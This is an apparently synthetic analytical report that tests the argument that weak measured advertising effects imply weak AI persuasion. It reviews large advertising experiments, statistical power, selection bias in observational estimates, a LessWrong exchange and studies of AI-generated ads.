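# What the Measured Weakness of Advertising Implies for Forecasting AI Persuasion

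## The argument from weak advertising and the terms needed to judge it

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can write a leaflet or a social media post and can also hold a conversation, answering objections as they come up. Forecasts of its influence run from almost none to a threat to democratic government. Evidence from ordinary life is still thin, so forecasters look for an older technology with a longer record, and advertising is an obvious candidate. Companies have run randomised experiments on it with millions of people, and most of the effects they found are small. A sceptic can build a short argument on that record:

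1. Advertising has tiny measured effects.
2. Advertisers have had a great deal of money and many decades in which to improve, so advertising shows roughly what persuasion at scale can do.
3. AI persuasion is like advertising in the respects that matter.

Therefore AI persuasion will stay weak.

The argument treats advertising as a reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting estimate. It depends on Premise 2 more than it seems to, because if advertisers were amateurs, their small effects would be poor evidence of what better persuaders could do. Advertisers have certainly spent heavily. Google alone has earned more than $1.6 trillion in advertising revenue since 2001, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* But revenue shows only what advertisers were willing to pay, and an ad that costs a fraction of a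 cent to show can be profitable while changing almost nobody's mind. Advertisers also aim for profit rather than the largest possible change in each person. Where ads are cheap and salespeople are expensive, the profitable choice is often to reach a huge number of people and influence each very slightly. After decades of practice, advertisers may therefore have found the best persuasion available at that price, which could be some way below the strongest persuasion possible.

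Language models make tailored messages cheaper. *Large Language Models and Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2023) put the cost of processing about 800 words with GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, at pennies. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny compares a message from such a model to a pitch from a seller who knows everything about one buyer. Teeny is describing what models could do, and they may fall short. If they don't, salespeople are a better reference class than billboards, and premise 3 is doubtful.

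### The exchange under Barnes's post

Commenters made the sceptical case under *Risks from AI persuasion*, which the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 December 2021. Barnes had already conceded a good deal to the sceptics in the post. She wrote that there were no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans had switched their leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. The propaganda studies she reviewed found shifts of perhaps one or two percentage points of the vote, though mostly from very light doses, such as a few minutes of television a week. She also argued that evolution should have left few easy tricks, because people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in ancestral environments.

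One commenter objected to the line about scalable influence, writing that direct-response marketing has a robust evidence base showing that certain arguments persuade people to buy things at scale. (Direct-response ads ask for an immediate purchase or sign-up, as mail-order letters do. Brand advertising tries to build a brand's reputation over time.) A second commenter answered that there was "a pretty robust evidence base that the effects of advertising are tiny", and that less rigorous methods greatly overestimate them. The first replied that those studies all concerned brand advertising, and that tests of direct-response ads give results anyone can see at once.

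The sceptic then cited a study that was hard to dismiss as brand advertising. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, with 2.2 billion observations. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and conversions by 8%, a conversion being whatever final step the advertiser counts, often a purchase. The sceptic considered these effects small. The defender of direct response pointed out that this was the only positive result on the sceptic's list and the only one about the relevant kind of ad. The sceptic said they had chosen it for that reason, because it had the largest sample and the most favourable result and still did not support the defender's claim. When the sceptic kept asking for the literature on the other side, the defender referred to the long history of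 A/B testing and offered to suggest books, but named no study.

The sceptic had the stronger case on the evidence they presented. An A/B test compares two versions of an ad, so it shows which version sells more, but not how many buyers would have bought anyway. Measuring that requires a comparison group that sees no ad. But the defender had a point that neither of them developed. If a letter offers something that people cannot buy elsewhere, hardly anyone would have bought it without the letter, so the number of orders is a fair measure of the letter's effect.

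Neither side questioned premise 3. Both assumed that the record of advertising bears on what AI could do, and they argued about what that record was. (The sceptic never stated the conclusion about AI, so the numbered version above adds it.) Yet the post contained a reason to doubt premise 3. Barnes held that the scarce ingredient in existing persuasion is personal interaction time. A friend or a partner probably changes a person's views far more than any campaign does, and no campaign can afford to spend that much time with each person. An AI companion or assistant could, and she thought its influence might resemble that of "an opinionated and charismatic spouse".

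Barnes estimated the chances that three persuasive technologies would each be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning. She gave 15% to AI so persuasive that, after talking with it for as long as they liked, about half of people would trust it above other sources, even though they knew beforehand that it might be lying. She gave 30% to a companion with roughly a partner's influence on opinions, and 30% to an assistant that people would come to rely on for advice and news. She called these "very made-up numbers", and they should be read as rough guesses. It was consistent for her to accept most of the evidence for weak persuasion in short encounters and still see a substantial chance of strong persuasion over long ones.

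In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence (reproduced in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). His prediction and the sceptic's conclusion can both be true, because "superhuman" compares a model with people, while "weak" refers to the size of the effect. If the best human persuaders barely move anyone, a model could outdo them all and still have little effect. Altman was also predicting a capability, whereas the sceptic is predicting an outcome, which also depends on whether people are willing to listen to the model. Tadepalli reports that frontier models have now out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations with study participants. This supports Altman's expectation about persuasive skill but doesn't settle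 whether the sceptic is right about the outcome.

### One conversation, two experiments

An invented example shows how the same conversation can look strong in one experiment and weak in another. A city plans a tram line, and researchers want to know whether talking with an AI model makes residents more favourable to it. They randomly assign 2,000 residents to a treatment group and a control group of 1,000 each. In a randomised experiment like this one, chance alone decides who goes in which group, so the groups are alike on average at the start, and a later difference too large for chance to explain must come from the treatment. The researchers email the treatment group a link to the model, which argues for the tram, and send the control group nothing. A week later, all 2,000 people rate the tram from 0 to 100.

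Of the 1,000 people who get the email, 100 open the link and have the conversation, and the other 900 ignore it. The control group's mean rating is 50 and the treatment group's is 51. This 1-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone in the treatment group, whether or not they had the conversation.

However, only a tenth of the group, 100 people, talked to the model. If the email by itself changed nobody's rating, those 100 people account for the whole difference, and their ratings must have risen by an average of 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 points. Statisticians call this effect among those reached the complier average causal effect. If the email annoyed some of the people who ignored it and so changed their ratings, the intention-to-treat effect would still be valid, but the 10-point estimate would not.

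Other studies use other scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. The SD measures how widely individual answers spread around their mean. With an SD of 25 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.04 SD and the effect among those reached is 0.4 SD. A reader's impression will depend heavily on which figure they see.

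The tram study is a field experiment, in which people may or may not see the message in ordinary life. Most experiments on AI persuasion so far have been survey experiments, in which paid participants see a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. Suppose the researchers pay 2,000 other residents to take part, and all 1,000 in the treatment group talk with the model because they agreed to, which is called forced exposure. If these people react as the 100 volunteers did, the difference between the groups is now 10 points. But they may well react differently, because people who open a link about a tram may be unusually curious or undecided, and paid participants may be unusually patient.

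With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 25, chance typically moves the difference between the means by about 1.1 points in either direction. That is slightly more than the field experiment's 1-point effect, so the experiment has only about a one-in-seven chance of distinguishing that effect from zero. This probability of detecting an effect of a given size, if it exists, is called statistical power. The survey experiment would detect its 10-point effect almost every time.

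What separates the two experiments is a step that comes before any argument. The political scientist John Zaller, in work from the early 1990s, divided persuasion into reception, in which a person encounters a message and takes it in, and acceptance, in which the message changes the person's view. "Delivery" is a convenient name for the first step, since it puts the stress on getting a message to someone who attends to it. In the example the two steps multiply:

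intention-to-treat effect = share of people reached × effect among those reached

Zaller also noticed that attention to politics can have opposite effects on whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. People who follow politics closely receive most of the messages but accept few of them because they already have firm views. People who pay little attention might be easier to move, but messages seldom reach them.

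Delivery is often the harder step. By an estimate in Schneier on Security, a campaign worker might have to knock on 50 doors over two hours to find one voter willing to talk, a delivery rate of 2%. If the worker then raised every willing voter's rating of the tram by 10 points, the average over all 50 homes would rise by 0.2 points. Tadepalli makes the same point about AI, writing in a subtitle that models can out-debate people, "but they can't make you listen". Online ads have a milder form of this problem, since an ad can load without anyone looking at it. A forced-exposure experiment removes the delivery step and measures only the effect on people who receive the message, while an ordinary advertising experiment measures that effect multiplied by the delivery rate. Some of the gap between "strong" AI and "weak" advertising comes from this difference alone.

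### What "weak" can mean

The sceptic's conclusion that "AI persuasion is weak" is also ambiguous, because it can make at least two claims. The first is that a single conversation has a small effect on the person who has it. This seems false in the tram example, where the effect is 0.4 SD, which is a lot for one chat. The second is that AI shifts a whole population only slightly, which is true in the example, where the shift is 1 point in 100. The second claim can be true even when the first is false, if few people talk to the model. It could then become false if many more people started talking to the model, even if the model's arguments didn't improve.

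The broadest claim, that AI persuasion endangers no individual or institution, does not follow from either of the narrower ones. An average shift of ten points across 100 people could mean that each person moved ten points, or that 20 people moved 50 points and the other 80 did not move. The average is therefore close to irrelevant if the worry is about someone who falls under the sway of a companion app, or about one official with access to something important. Institutions can also be sensitive to small shifts. One or two percentage points of the vote, the range Barnes took from the propaganda studies, is a small change in public opinion but enough to decide a close election. Another commenter under her post called "really dangerous" a future in which no chatbot is especially eloquent, but AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of partisan media, from a supposed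 2 percentile points on the ideological spectrum to 4 for every weekly hour of exposure.

Small measured effects of advertising are most directly relevant to the second claim, about populations. They are relevant to the first only after some allowance for delivery, and are hardly relevant to the third.

The next two sections examine premise 1, covering whether experiments with a million people can measure effects this small and how small the effects are by different standards. The first also tests premise 2, since advertisers who cannot measure an effect will have trouble improving it. The report then uses political advertising to check premises 1 and 3 together, because it aims to change votes and opinions, the outcomes that most worry people about AI. The remaining arguments for and against premise 3 are grouped by Zaller's two steps, into what a conversation with an adaptive model adds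 to acceptance and how often such conversations reach anyone outside an experiment. These sections provide the basis for a forecast on the conclusion and for advice on how an evaluation of a model's persuasiveness should measure both steps.

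## Why advertising experiments with a million people can be uninformative

Premise 1 of the sceptic's argument is that advertising has tiny measured effects. The experiments behind this premise are very large by the standards of social science, but even a test on a million people often doesn't give a clear answer. People's purchases vary so much for reasons unrelated to any ad that a profitable campaign and a useless one can produce almost identical sales figures.

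Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, documented the problem using 25 field experiments on display ads, the banners and boxes around the content of a web page. Large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. Nineteen experiments tracked customers' purchases, and six tracked new accounts at financial firms. The median campaign cost $75,000, reached more than a million people and lasted two weeks. Conditions for research were good because eligibility for the ads was random and the researchers could link the ads each person saw to that person's purchases, including those in shops.

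The advertisers wanted to know their return on investment, which is the profit a campaign causes, minus its cost, as a percentage of that cost. The return is −100% if the ads change nobody's behaviour and 0% if the extra profit just covers the cost. In the median experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the return (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) was about 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser with an estimate of 0% might have lost half its money or made 50% on it.

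Lewis and Rao then checked whether each experiment could reliably detect smaller and smaller differences in return, counting statistical power of about 90% as reliable. Ten of the 25 could distinguish ads that did nothing from ads that broke even. Only three could distinguish breaking even from a 50% return, which would be very high for a two-week investment. None could distinguish breaking even from a 10% return. The best experiment would have needed seven times as many people to do that, and the median retail experiment 61 times as many.

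### A profitable campaign that is hard to see

Lewis and Rao built a representative campaign from the median figures of the retail experiments. The retailer spends 14 cents per person, enough to show each one 20 to 100 ads. Over the two weeks, its customers spend an average of $7 each, but the standard deviation is $75 because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. Suppose the ads raise average sales by 35 cents, or 5%. Half of that is gross profit, so the retailer earns 17.5 cents on 14 cents of advertising, a return of 25%.

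Whether an experiment will detect the 35 cents depends on how far chance alone moves the comparison. With N people in a group, the group's average varies by chance with a variance of SD²/N. The experiment compares two such averages, and their variances add up to 2 × SD²/N. The square root of that sum, SD × √(2/N), is the standard error, the typical size of the chance difference between the groups. Dividing the effect by the standard error gives the t-statistic to expect:

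t = √(N/2) × (effect ÷ SD)

The last term is the standardised effect, here 0.35 ÷ 75, or 0.0047. With 2 million people in all, N is 1 million, √(N/2) is 707, and t is 3.30, so the effect is more than three times the typical chance difference. With 200,000 people, N is 100,000, √(N/2) is 224, and t is 1.04, so the effect is about the same size as the typical chance difference.

The retailer's actual t-statistic will vary around these values. Lewis and Rao call a result significant if t exceeds 1.65, which happens only 5% of the time when the ads have no effect. The larger experiment would exceed 1.65 about 95% of the time, but the smaller one would do so only 26% of the time, even though the campaign earns a good profit.

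Because of the square root, doubling t takes four times as many people, which is why the multiples above are so large. The retailer can also reduce the noise by accounting for what each customer bought before the campaign, but this doesn't help enough. Those records can explain up to 40% of the variance in sales. Even if they explained half, the standard error would shrink by only 29%, as much as it would from doubling the sample. Sales also vary less at these retailers than at some other advertisers. Lewis and Rao estimate that the monthly SD for a car maker is about 20 times the mean, compared with about ten times for the retailers.

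They also imagined, half-jokingly, an advertiser that could randomise a Super Bowl commercial across individual viewers. A company needs about $2.1 billion in annual revenue to afford the slot. But the larger the company, the more its ordinary sales fluctuate in dollars, and the harder it is to detect the return on one commercial. With a 50% gross margin, a company with more than about $3.5 billion in revenue could not tell a 10% return from breaking even. To detect a 5% return, its revenue could be no more than $1.7 billion, which is too little to afford the slot.

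The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that an informative experiment easily requires more than 10 million person-weeks. Following 5 million people for two weeks would provide 10 million.

### What a null result is worth

Sceptics about advertising can point to many null results, in which the difference between the groups is small enough for chance to explain. How much each one should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under each competing explanation. For the representative campaign, suppose that the ads either do nothing or return 25%.

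| People in the experiment | Chance of a null if the ads do nothing | Chance of a null if they return 25% | Odds the null gives for "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95% | 74% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 million | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 |

The odds in the last column are the second column divided by the third. Suppose someone's prior for "no effect", the probability they gave it before seeing the evidence, was 50%. They should move to 56% after a null result from the smaller experiment, and to 95% after a null result from the larger one. The smaller experiment barely changes the probability even though it includes as many people as a mid-sized city.

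Counting null results doesn't solve this problem. Ten independent nulls from experiments with 200,000 people each would multiply to odds of about 12 to 1, lower than the odds from one null in an experiment with the same 2 million people. A reviewer who has the ten estimates should pool them instead of counting how many were significant.

Significant results from small experiments mislead in the opposite direction. With 200,000 people, the standard error is about 34 cents, so an estimate must be at least 1.65 times that, or about 55 cents, to be significant. Every significant estimate will exaggerate the true 35 cents by more than half. An advertiser who gets one will believe the return was nearly 100% or better, when it was 25%. If researchers publish mainly their significant findings, readers will overestimate the effect of ads.

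So the retailer with a null result from 200,000 people has learned very little about whether to run the ads again, but it has learned that the campaign has a very small effect on the average person, which matters for the sceptic's argument. If the estimate is exactly zero, the confidence interval stretches to about 66 cents either way. That range includes both a total loss and a return of 135%, yet 66 cents is less than 0.01 SD. In the tram example, talking to the model moved people by 0.4 SD. The equivalent here would be $30 of extra sales per person, which an experiment with a few hundred people would usually detect. But an increase that large would multiply the $7 average by more than five, so an SD of sales is a demanding standard for an ad.

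Later and larger experiments confirm this. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) studied 663 Facebook experiments, chosen to represent the large ones that advertisers run there in the United States. The median experiment had 7.3 million people. For purchases and other outcomes at the end of the buying process, about 60% of the results were significant, but the effects were small. The median lift, meaning the percentage increase in the outcome among people who saw the ads, was 5%, and the median standardised effect was 0.0036, slightly below that of Lewis and Rao's representative campaign. Advertisers who don't choose to run experiments may get different results, but better measurement has not revealed large effects that were obscured by noise in earlier experiments.

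Slow effects are a more serious gap. An ad might influence people for months, but almost no experiment looks for that, because measuring for longer usually makes the result less precise. Each extra week adds a full week of noise but a shrinking amount of effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that another week improves precision only if its effect is more than half the average of the weeks before it. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, it has to raise them by more than 1.75% in the third for that week to improve precision. Researchers therefore tend to stop after one to four weeks. The tiny effects the sceptic cites were measured over about a month, so a campaign that built up loyalty over years could look the same in these data as one that people forgot at once.

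### Why advertisers' own figures look so much better

Most advertisers rely on observational estimates rather than experiments. They compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't and try to adjust for the differences between them. Lewis and Rao quote a 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article by the president of comScore, a company that sells data to web publishers and advertisers. He called it "straightforward" to measure an online ad's effect on online sales by finding out who viewed the ad and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. He reported a 300% improvement by this method. Lewis and Rao remark that if ads worked that well, they should cost at least ten times as much.

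The flaw is selection bias. Advertisers pay to reach likely buyers, so the people who see an ad would have bought more than others even without it. In an example of Lewis and Rao's, an ad pays for itself by winning over one viewer in 6,000. If the viewers were already 10 percentage points likelier to buy than non-viewers, the gap due to selection is 600 times the effect of the ad. (Lewis and Rao write "10% higher" and describe this as very modest targeting, but their figure of 600 only works with percentage points. If 1% of people buy the product anyway, viewers who are a tenth likelier to buy differ by 0.1 points, and selection is six times the effect. That would still ruin the estimate.)

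In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) used Facebook's records to check how large the bias is in practice. They set aside the control groups from 15 randomised experiments and tried to recover the experimental results from the remaining data, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. Selection affected who saw the ads in several ways. People who spend more time online see more ads and also do more of their shopping there. Facebook's software shows ads more often to users who are predicted to respond. And an ad appears only when it wins an auction against other ads, and the outcome depends on who else wants to reach that user.

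In one experiment, a retailer targeted 25.5 million users. Those who saw its ads bought about three times as often as targeted users who did not see them. Comparison with the control group showed that the ads actually raised purchases by 73% among those who saw them. Matching people by age and gender, a common method in the industry, gave an estimate of 222%. Some methods came close when they used much richer data, and one gave 74%.

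Observational methods were far less accurate in other experiments. In one, only 6.6% of the test group saw the ads, and they bought about 40 times as often as the rest, though the ads had raised their purchases by just 2.4%. The closest observational estimate was 1,306%, more than 500 times too high. In another, the true lift was also 2.4%, but most methods gave negative estimates. In half of the experiments that measured purchases, every method was wrong by a factor of about three or more, and an advertiser can't know in advance whether the methods will be accurate for its own campaign.

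The larger Facebook study repeated the exercise with over 5,000 facts about each user and modern machine-learning methods. The better of its two methods gave a median lift of 24% for purchases and similar outcomes, compared with 5% in the experiments. For early steps such as viewing a page, it gave 83% instead of 29%. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because Facebook does not keep a full record of why each auction turned out as it did, so even Facebook could not reconstruct afterwards how users were selected to see the ads.

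The sceptic who commented on Barnes's post was right that less rigorous methods greatly overestimate the effects of advertising. This supports premise 1 but raises doubts about premise 2. If advertisers have spent decades reading figures that are several times too high, and sometimes hundreds of times, it is unclear what they were improving.

### Whether advertisers had anything to optimise against

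Premise 2 is that money and time have pushed advertising close to the limit of what persuasion at scale can do. For that to happen, advertisers have to see which campaigns persuade people, keep those and drop the others. Lewis and Rao argue that this information is so scarce that there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms spend. Mistaken beliefs about advertising can then survive, because nothing in a firm's results shows that they are wrong.

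Lewis and Rao's own evidence for this is suggestive. They looked for similar companies in the same industry with very different advertising budgets and found several. The online brokerages ETrade and TD Ameritrade had similar business models and identical gross margins, yet ETrade spent 12.6% of its revenue on ads, about seven times TD Ameritrade's share. Strong competition and clear feedback should have brought those shares closer together. But firms can differ in strategy for good reasons that don't show up in their accounts, and Lewis and Rao say the comparison is not conclusive.

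In 2012 eBay ran a better test by stopping its ads on searches that included its own name. Traffic barely changed, because people who had searched for eBay clicked the free link instead. The company dropped these ads and saved over $50 million a year. The business press covered the results widely when they became public in March 2013. Any firm could repeat the test by temporarily pausing its own ads.

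Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used Bing search records to see what other firms did next. Rao also co-wrote the study of 25 experiments. Among firms in eBay's position, with no rivals regularly advertising on their names, about 11% stopped advertising on their own names. Sharp changes in advertising that could have been experiments did not become more frequent. Many firms hardly needed a new experiment, because 72% of those in eBay's position had at some point changed their advertising abruptly enough to reveal its effect. Yet the size of that effect did not predict whether a firm was still advertising later. Rao and Simonov suspect a conflict of interest inside companies. The marketing manager who would run the test can expect it to expose past mistakes or shrink the budget, and a finance director who would welcome the result may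 never ask for the test.

This counts against premise 2 more than noise does. Feedback on search ads for a company's own name was easy to get and fairly clear, yet most firms did not act on it. But this is one type of ad on one search engine, and other evidence points the other way. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) reports a large field experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which ads significantly raised revenue. Returns differed among advertisers by spending, age and engagement, in a pattern consistent with learning by doing. The same pattern could also arise if advertisers with poor returns gave up, but it would be surprising if no advertisers had learned anything.

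### The reply from people who test ads for a living

The claim that advertisers lack feedback conflicts with some practitioners' experience. A commenter who works in advertising objected to it under *Why Do Firms Buy Ads?*, an Overcoming Bias post that discusses Lewis and Rao's paper. The commenter said that advertisers always test, by running a campaign in selected cities or neighbourhoods and comparing sales with similar places elsewhere, and that they regard this as a central part of the job. The paper also surprised a World Bank blogger, who had read that the bank Capital One runs more than 60,000 experiments a year.

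Comparing cities gives weak evidence about advertising because there are few of them and sales in each fluctuate for other reasons. Unless the campaign is assigned at random, someone must also judge which cities are similar. eBay ran a randomised comparison of this kind for ads on searches that did not mention its name, in an experiment that Lewis and Rao value at tens of millions of dollars. The best estimate was that the ads increased sales by 0.44%, a return of −68%. The confidence interval for the increase ran from −0.77% to 1.66%, so even eBay could not rule out that the ads were profitable.

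A/B testing, which the defender of direct response brought up under Barnes's post, is a stronger reply. Suppose a company sends two versions of an email to 100,000 people each, and 1% of recipients click on the link in one version and 1.2% in the other. The formula gives a t of 4.3, so the second version clearly wins, even though 200,000 people were far too few to show whether the display ads had raised sales. Companies can run thousands of such tests and steadily increase clicks, though not necessarily sales. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, say click rates have made automated targeting much more efficient, but warn that relying on them too heavily leads to poor spending decisions. The ads on eBay's name had an excellent click rate because the people clicking were already on their way to eBay.

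Targeting software that learns from clicks or purchases can easily raise its score by finding people who were about to click or buy anyway. Much of the optimisation in modern advertising has probably gone into finding such people, which doesn't make the ads more persuasive.

Direct-response marketing is the real exception. Lewis and Rao exclude small firms, new products and direct-response television from their conclusions, and Lewis and colleagues exclude single goods sold through direct channels. The formula shows why. If people can buy a $35 gadget only by answering a letter, and one recipient in 100 does, average sales rise by 35 cents per letter, as in the representative campaign. But there are no other sales to add noise, so the SD is about $3.50 instead of $75. About 2,200 people in each group are enough for a t of 3.30, where the retailer needed a million. A mail-order company can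 therefore test which of two letters sells more, and can keep improving its letters this way for decades.

The defender had a good point about the quality of feedback in direct response, but it doesn't rescue the sceptic's argument, because the two premises then draw on different kinds of advertising. The tiny effects in Lewis and Rao's study come from large firms using standard formats, which account for most advertising money and get poor feedback. The advertisers with good feedback are mostly outside this group. The sceptic would need randomised evidence that direct-response ads, after all that refinement, also have little effect on the people who receive them. The 15 Facebook experiments come closest, since all of those campaigns aimed at an immediate response. The median lift in purchases was under 3%, though it reached 450% for one advertiser. That gives the sceptic some support, but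 a platform's ordinary campaigns are far less refined than a letter that a company has rewritten for 20 years.

Lewis and Rao's argument also has a limit, because noise hides small improvements much better than large ones. If a retailer had found an ad ten times as strong as the representative one, raising sales by $3.50 per person, an experiment with 20,000 people would have given the same t of 3.30. Some advertiser would probably have noticed, and rivals would have copied it. The record of advertising is therefore reasonable evidence that no such ad was available to firms, at least in the formats they were using.

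Gradual progress would be much harder to detect. An ad 10% better than the representative one would raise sales by 38.5 cents instead of 35, and an experiment would need 200 million people to detect that difference with a t-statistic of 3.30. Yet 25 such improvements, compounded, would make an ad more than ten times as effective. Nobody knows whether that many are available. An advertiser measuring sales could not have found them one by one, but a developer who trains a model on the opinions people state right after a conversation has a much less noisy outcome to learn from.

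## How small advertising effects are, and by which yardstick

Most advertising experiments can show only that the effect is somewhere near zero, but a few are precise enough to estimate its size. Johnson, who co-wrote two of the largest studies of display ads, calls their effects "tiny" in *Inferno* (2023), a guide to experiments on such ads. The effects are tiny by the standards of most social science, yet some of them earn the advertiser a good profit. The word "tiny" can therefore support premise 1 only once we specify what the effects are being compared with.

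### What the most precise studies found

Johnson, Lewis and Reiley (2017), in *When Less Is More*, tested a clothing retailer's display ads on 3 million Yahoo users who had bought from the retailer before, and found that the ads raised sales by 3.6%. For two weeks the treatment group saw the retailer's ads, while the control group saw ads for Yahoo's search engine in the same places. From these substitute ads, the researchers could tell who in the control group would have seen the retailer's ads. They could then leave out everyone the campaign would never have reached, which removed a lot of noise.

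Those extra sales came to about three times what the retailer spent on the ads, according to INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales* (2017). If half of those sales was gross profit, as in Lewis and Rao's representative campaign, the return was about 50%. But 84% of the extra sales were in shops. A retailer that counted only online sales would have seen 48 cents of extra sales for each dollar of advertising, and would have concluded that it had lost about three-quarters of what it spent on the ads.

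The 432 experiments on Google's display network have this limitation, since they count only what people do on the advertiser's website. Their median lift in conversions was still 8%. Most campaigns had lifts between −9% and 83%, and 53 of the 184 that tracked conversions clearly raised them. The advertisers had chosen to run experiments, so they may not be typical.

That Google study, by Johnson and colleagues, also followed some of the campaigns for four weeks after they ended. The median campaign added only 2.9% to the extra visits it had already caused, and it brought in no further visitors. In about a third of campaigns the early gain shrank afterwards, which suggests that some of the extra visits would have happened later without the ads. But four weeks is a short follow-up, and the same paper cites television experiments, published in the 1990s, in which successful year-long campaigns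 roughly doubled their effect over the following two years.

The most discouraging estimates also come from television. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) covers 288 established brands of packaged consumer goods in American shops from 2010 to 2014. The median elasticity, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%, was 0.014, so doubling a brand's television advertising would raise its sales by about 1%.

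The median brand in the study sold $341 million a year and spent $10.5 million on television ads. For a brand with both of those figures, doubling the ads would cost another $10.5 million and add about $3.3 million in sales. At a 30% margin, those sales would bring in $1 million in profit before subtracting that cost. Shapiro and colleagues calculated a similarly poor median return of −88% on a week's advertising at the same margin, and found that more than 80% of the brands lost money on it.

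The study was observational and relied on the way companies buy television time. Advertisers reserve most slots long in advance and buy the rest from what is left, so the exact week and city in which an ad runs is partly an accident. The researchers used this chance variation to compare sales, adjusting for season, shop and national trends. The median elasticity hardly changed when they compared only neighbouring counties on either side of a television market's border. Some bias could remain, but the adjustments had cut the median from 0.030 to about half that, and advertisers' habit of buying more ads where sales are strong would normally push estimates up. The model also allows an ad to affect sales for up to a year, which partly answers the worry that short experiments miss slow effects. The study can't show how many people would buy a famous soft drink if its maker had never advertised.

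Earlier estimates were much larger. Reviews of published studies found an average elasticity above 0.15. Randomised television experiments in the 1980s, which varied advertising from household to household, found 0.05 for established products. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that journals favoured large estimates and that television ads became less effective after the 1980s.

eBay's experiment on paid search, with its estimated 0.44% increase in sales and return of −68%, belongs with the television results. Paid search ads appear next to the free results when someone looks for a product. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who ran the experiment and published it as *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that the ads did bring in people who were new to eBay or seldom bought there. Frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not change, accounted for most of the cost.

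Across these studies, profitability varies more than the size of the effect. The typical effects on purchases are all below 10%, but returns range from about −88% to +50% because costs and margins differ so much between advertisers.

### Who responds

The eBay result suggests that ads work best on people unfamiliar with the advertiser. But in another paper, Yahoo's Johnson, Lewis and Reiley reported that a retailer's online ads were especially effective on its most active customers and on people living near its shops (described in GlobeNewswire's *What Advertisers Need to Know About Turning Online Advertising into Store Traffic*, 2015).

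The two findings are consistent if an ad's effect depends on whether it gives people something they lack at that moment. A frequent eBay user who is searching for a camera already knows that eBay sells cameras and will find the free link. A regular customer of a clothing chain may not be thinking about clothes until a banner appears, and can easily act on the reminder if the shop is ten minutes away. This explanation comes after the fact, and the ads and products differ in other ways too.

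It would also predict larger effects for products that nobody has heard of. The television study covers only established brands, and Shapiro and colleagues say its results need not apply to new ones. But percentage lifts are a poor way to compare new brands with established ones. Ads that bring in ten extra sales give a 100% lift to a firm that was making ten sales and a 0.1% lift to one that was making 10,000. Very large lifts for new advertisers may therefore reflect how little they were selling before.

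### Ads made by AI

People made most of the ads in these studies. If AI-made ads did far better, the studies would be a poor guide to AI persuasion, even without considering AI's ability to persuade through conversation.

The largest randomised test is in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). Meta offers advertisers a language model that rewrites their ad text. The researchers used past cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same picture to train a scoring model to predict which text would get more clicks. They then trained a new version of the language model to write text that scored well. For ten weeks in early 2024, nearly 35,000 American advertisers received either this click-trained model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Click-through rates (clicks as a share of the times an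 ad appears) were 6.7% higher for advertisers with the click-trained model.

The 6.7% is the gain from giving a model the kind of feedback that advertisers usually lack, not an advantage over human writers, because both groups had an AI model. But the researchers trained on clicks because purchases were too rare and noisy. They also used a small model based on Llama 2, from 2023, and a current model might gain more or less from the same training.

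Several teams have compared AI-made pictures with human ones:

| Where the ads ran | Click-through rate of AI-made ads | Click-through rate of human-made ads |
|---|---|---|
| Taboola's ad platform, raw averages | 0.76% | 0.65% |
| Instagram, one outdoor-activities company | 0.98% | 0.65% |
| The same company, 18 months later | 3.38% | 3.24% |

The Taboola figures come from AdNews' *Study* (2026), which adds that AI-made and human-made ads performed about equally under the strictest statistical controls. Taboola commissioned the research. Netzer's *AI in Disguise* (2026) describes a comparison of 4,633 ads by the same advertisers under the same campaign conditions, drawn from more than 16 billion ad views. AI-made images got more clicks only when they did not look AI-made. The Instagram result comes from INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*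 (2026) and is for a system that learned from live tests which images drew clicks. Its lead over human designers was 51% at first and 4% in the later campaign. On Google's display network, fully AI-made ads had a 19% higher click-through rate than human-made ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

AI-made ads do well in surveys, too. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that participants preferred AI ads built on established principles of persuasion 59.1% of the time. When the ads were tailored to a reader's personality, AI and human versions did equally well. But preferring one ad to another is very different from buying the product.

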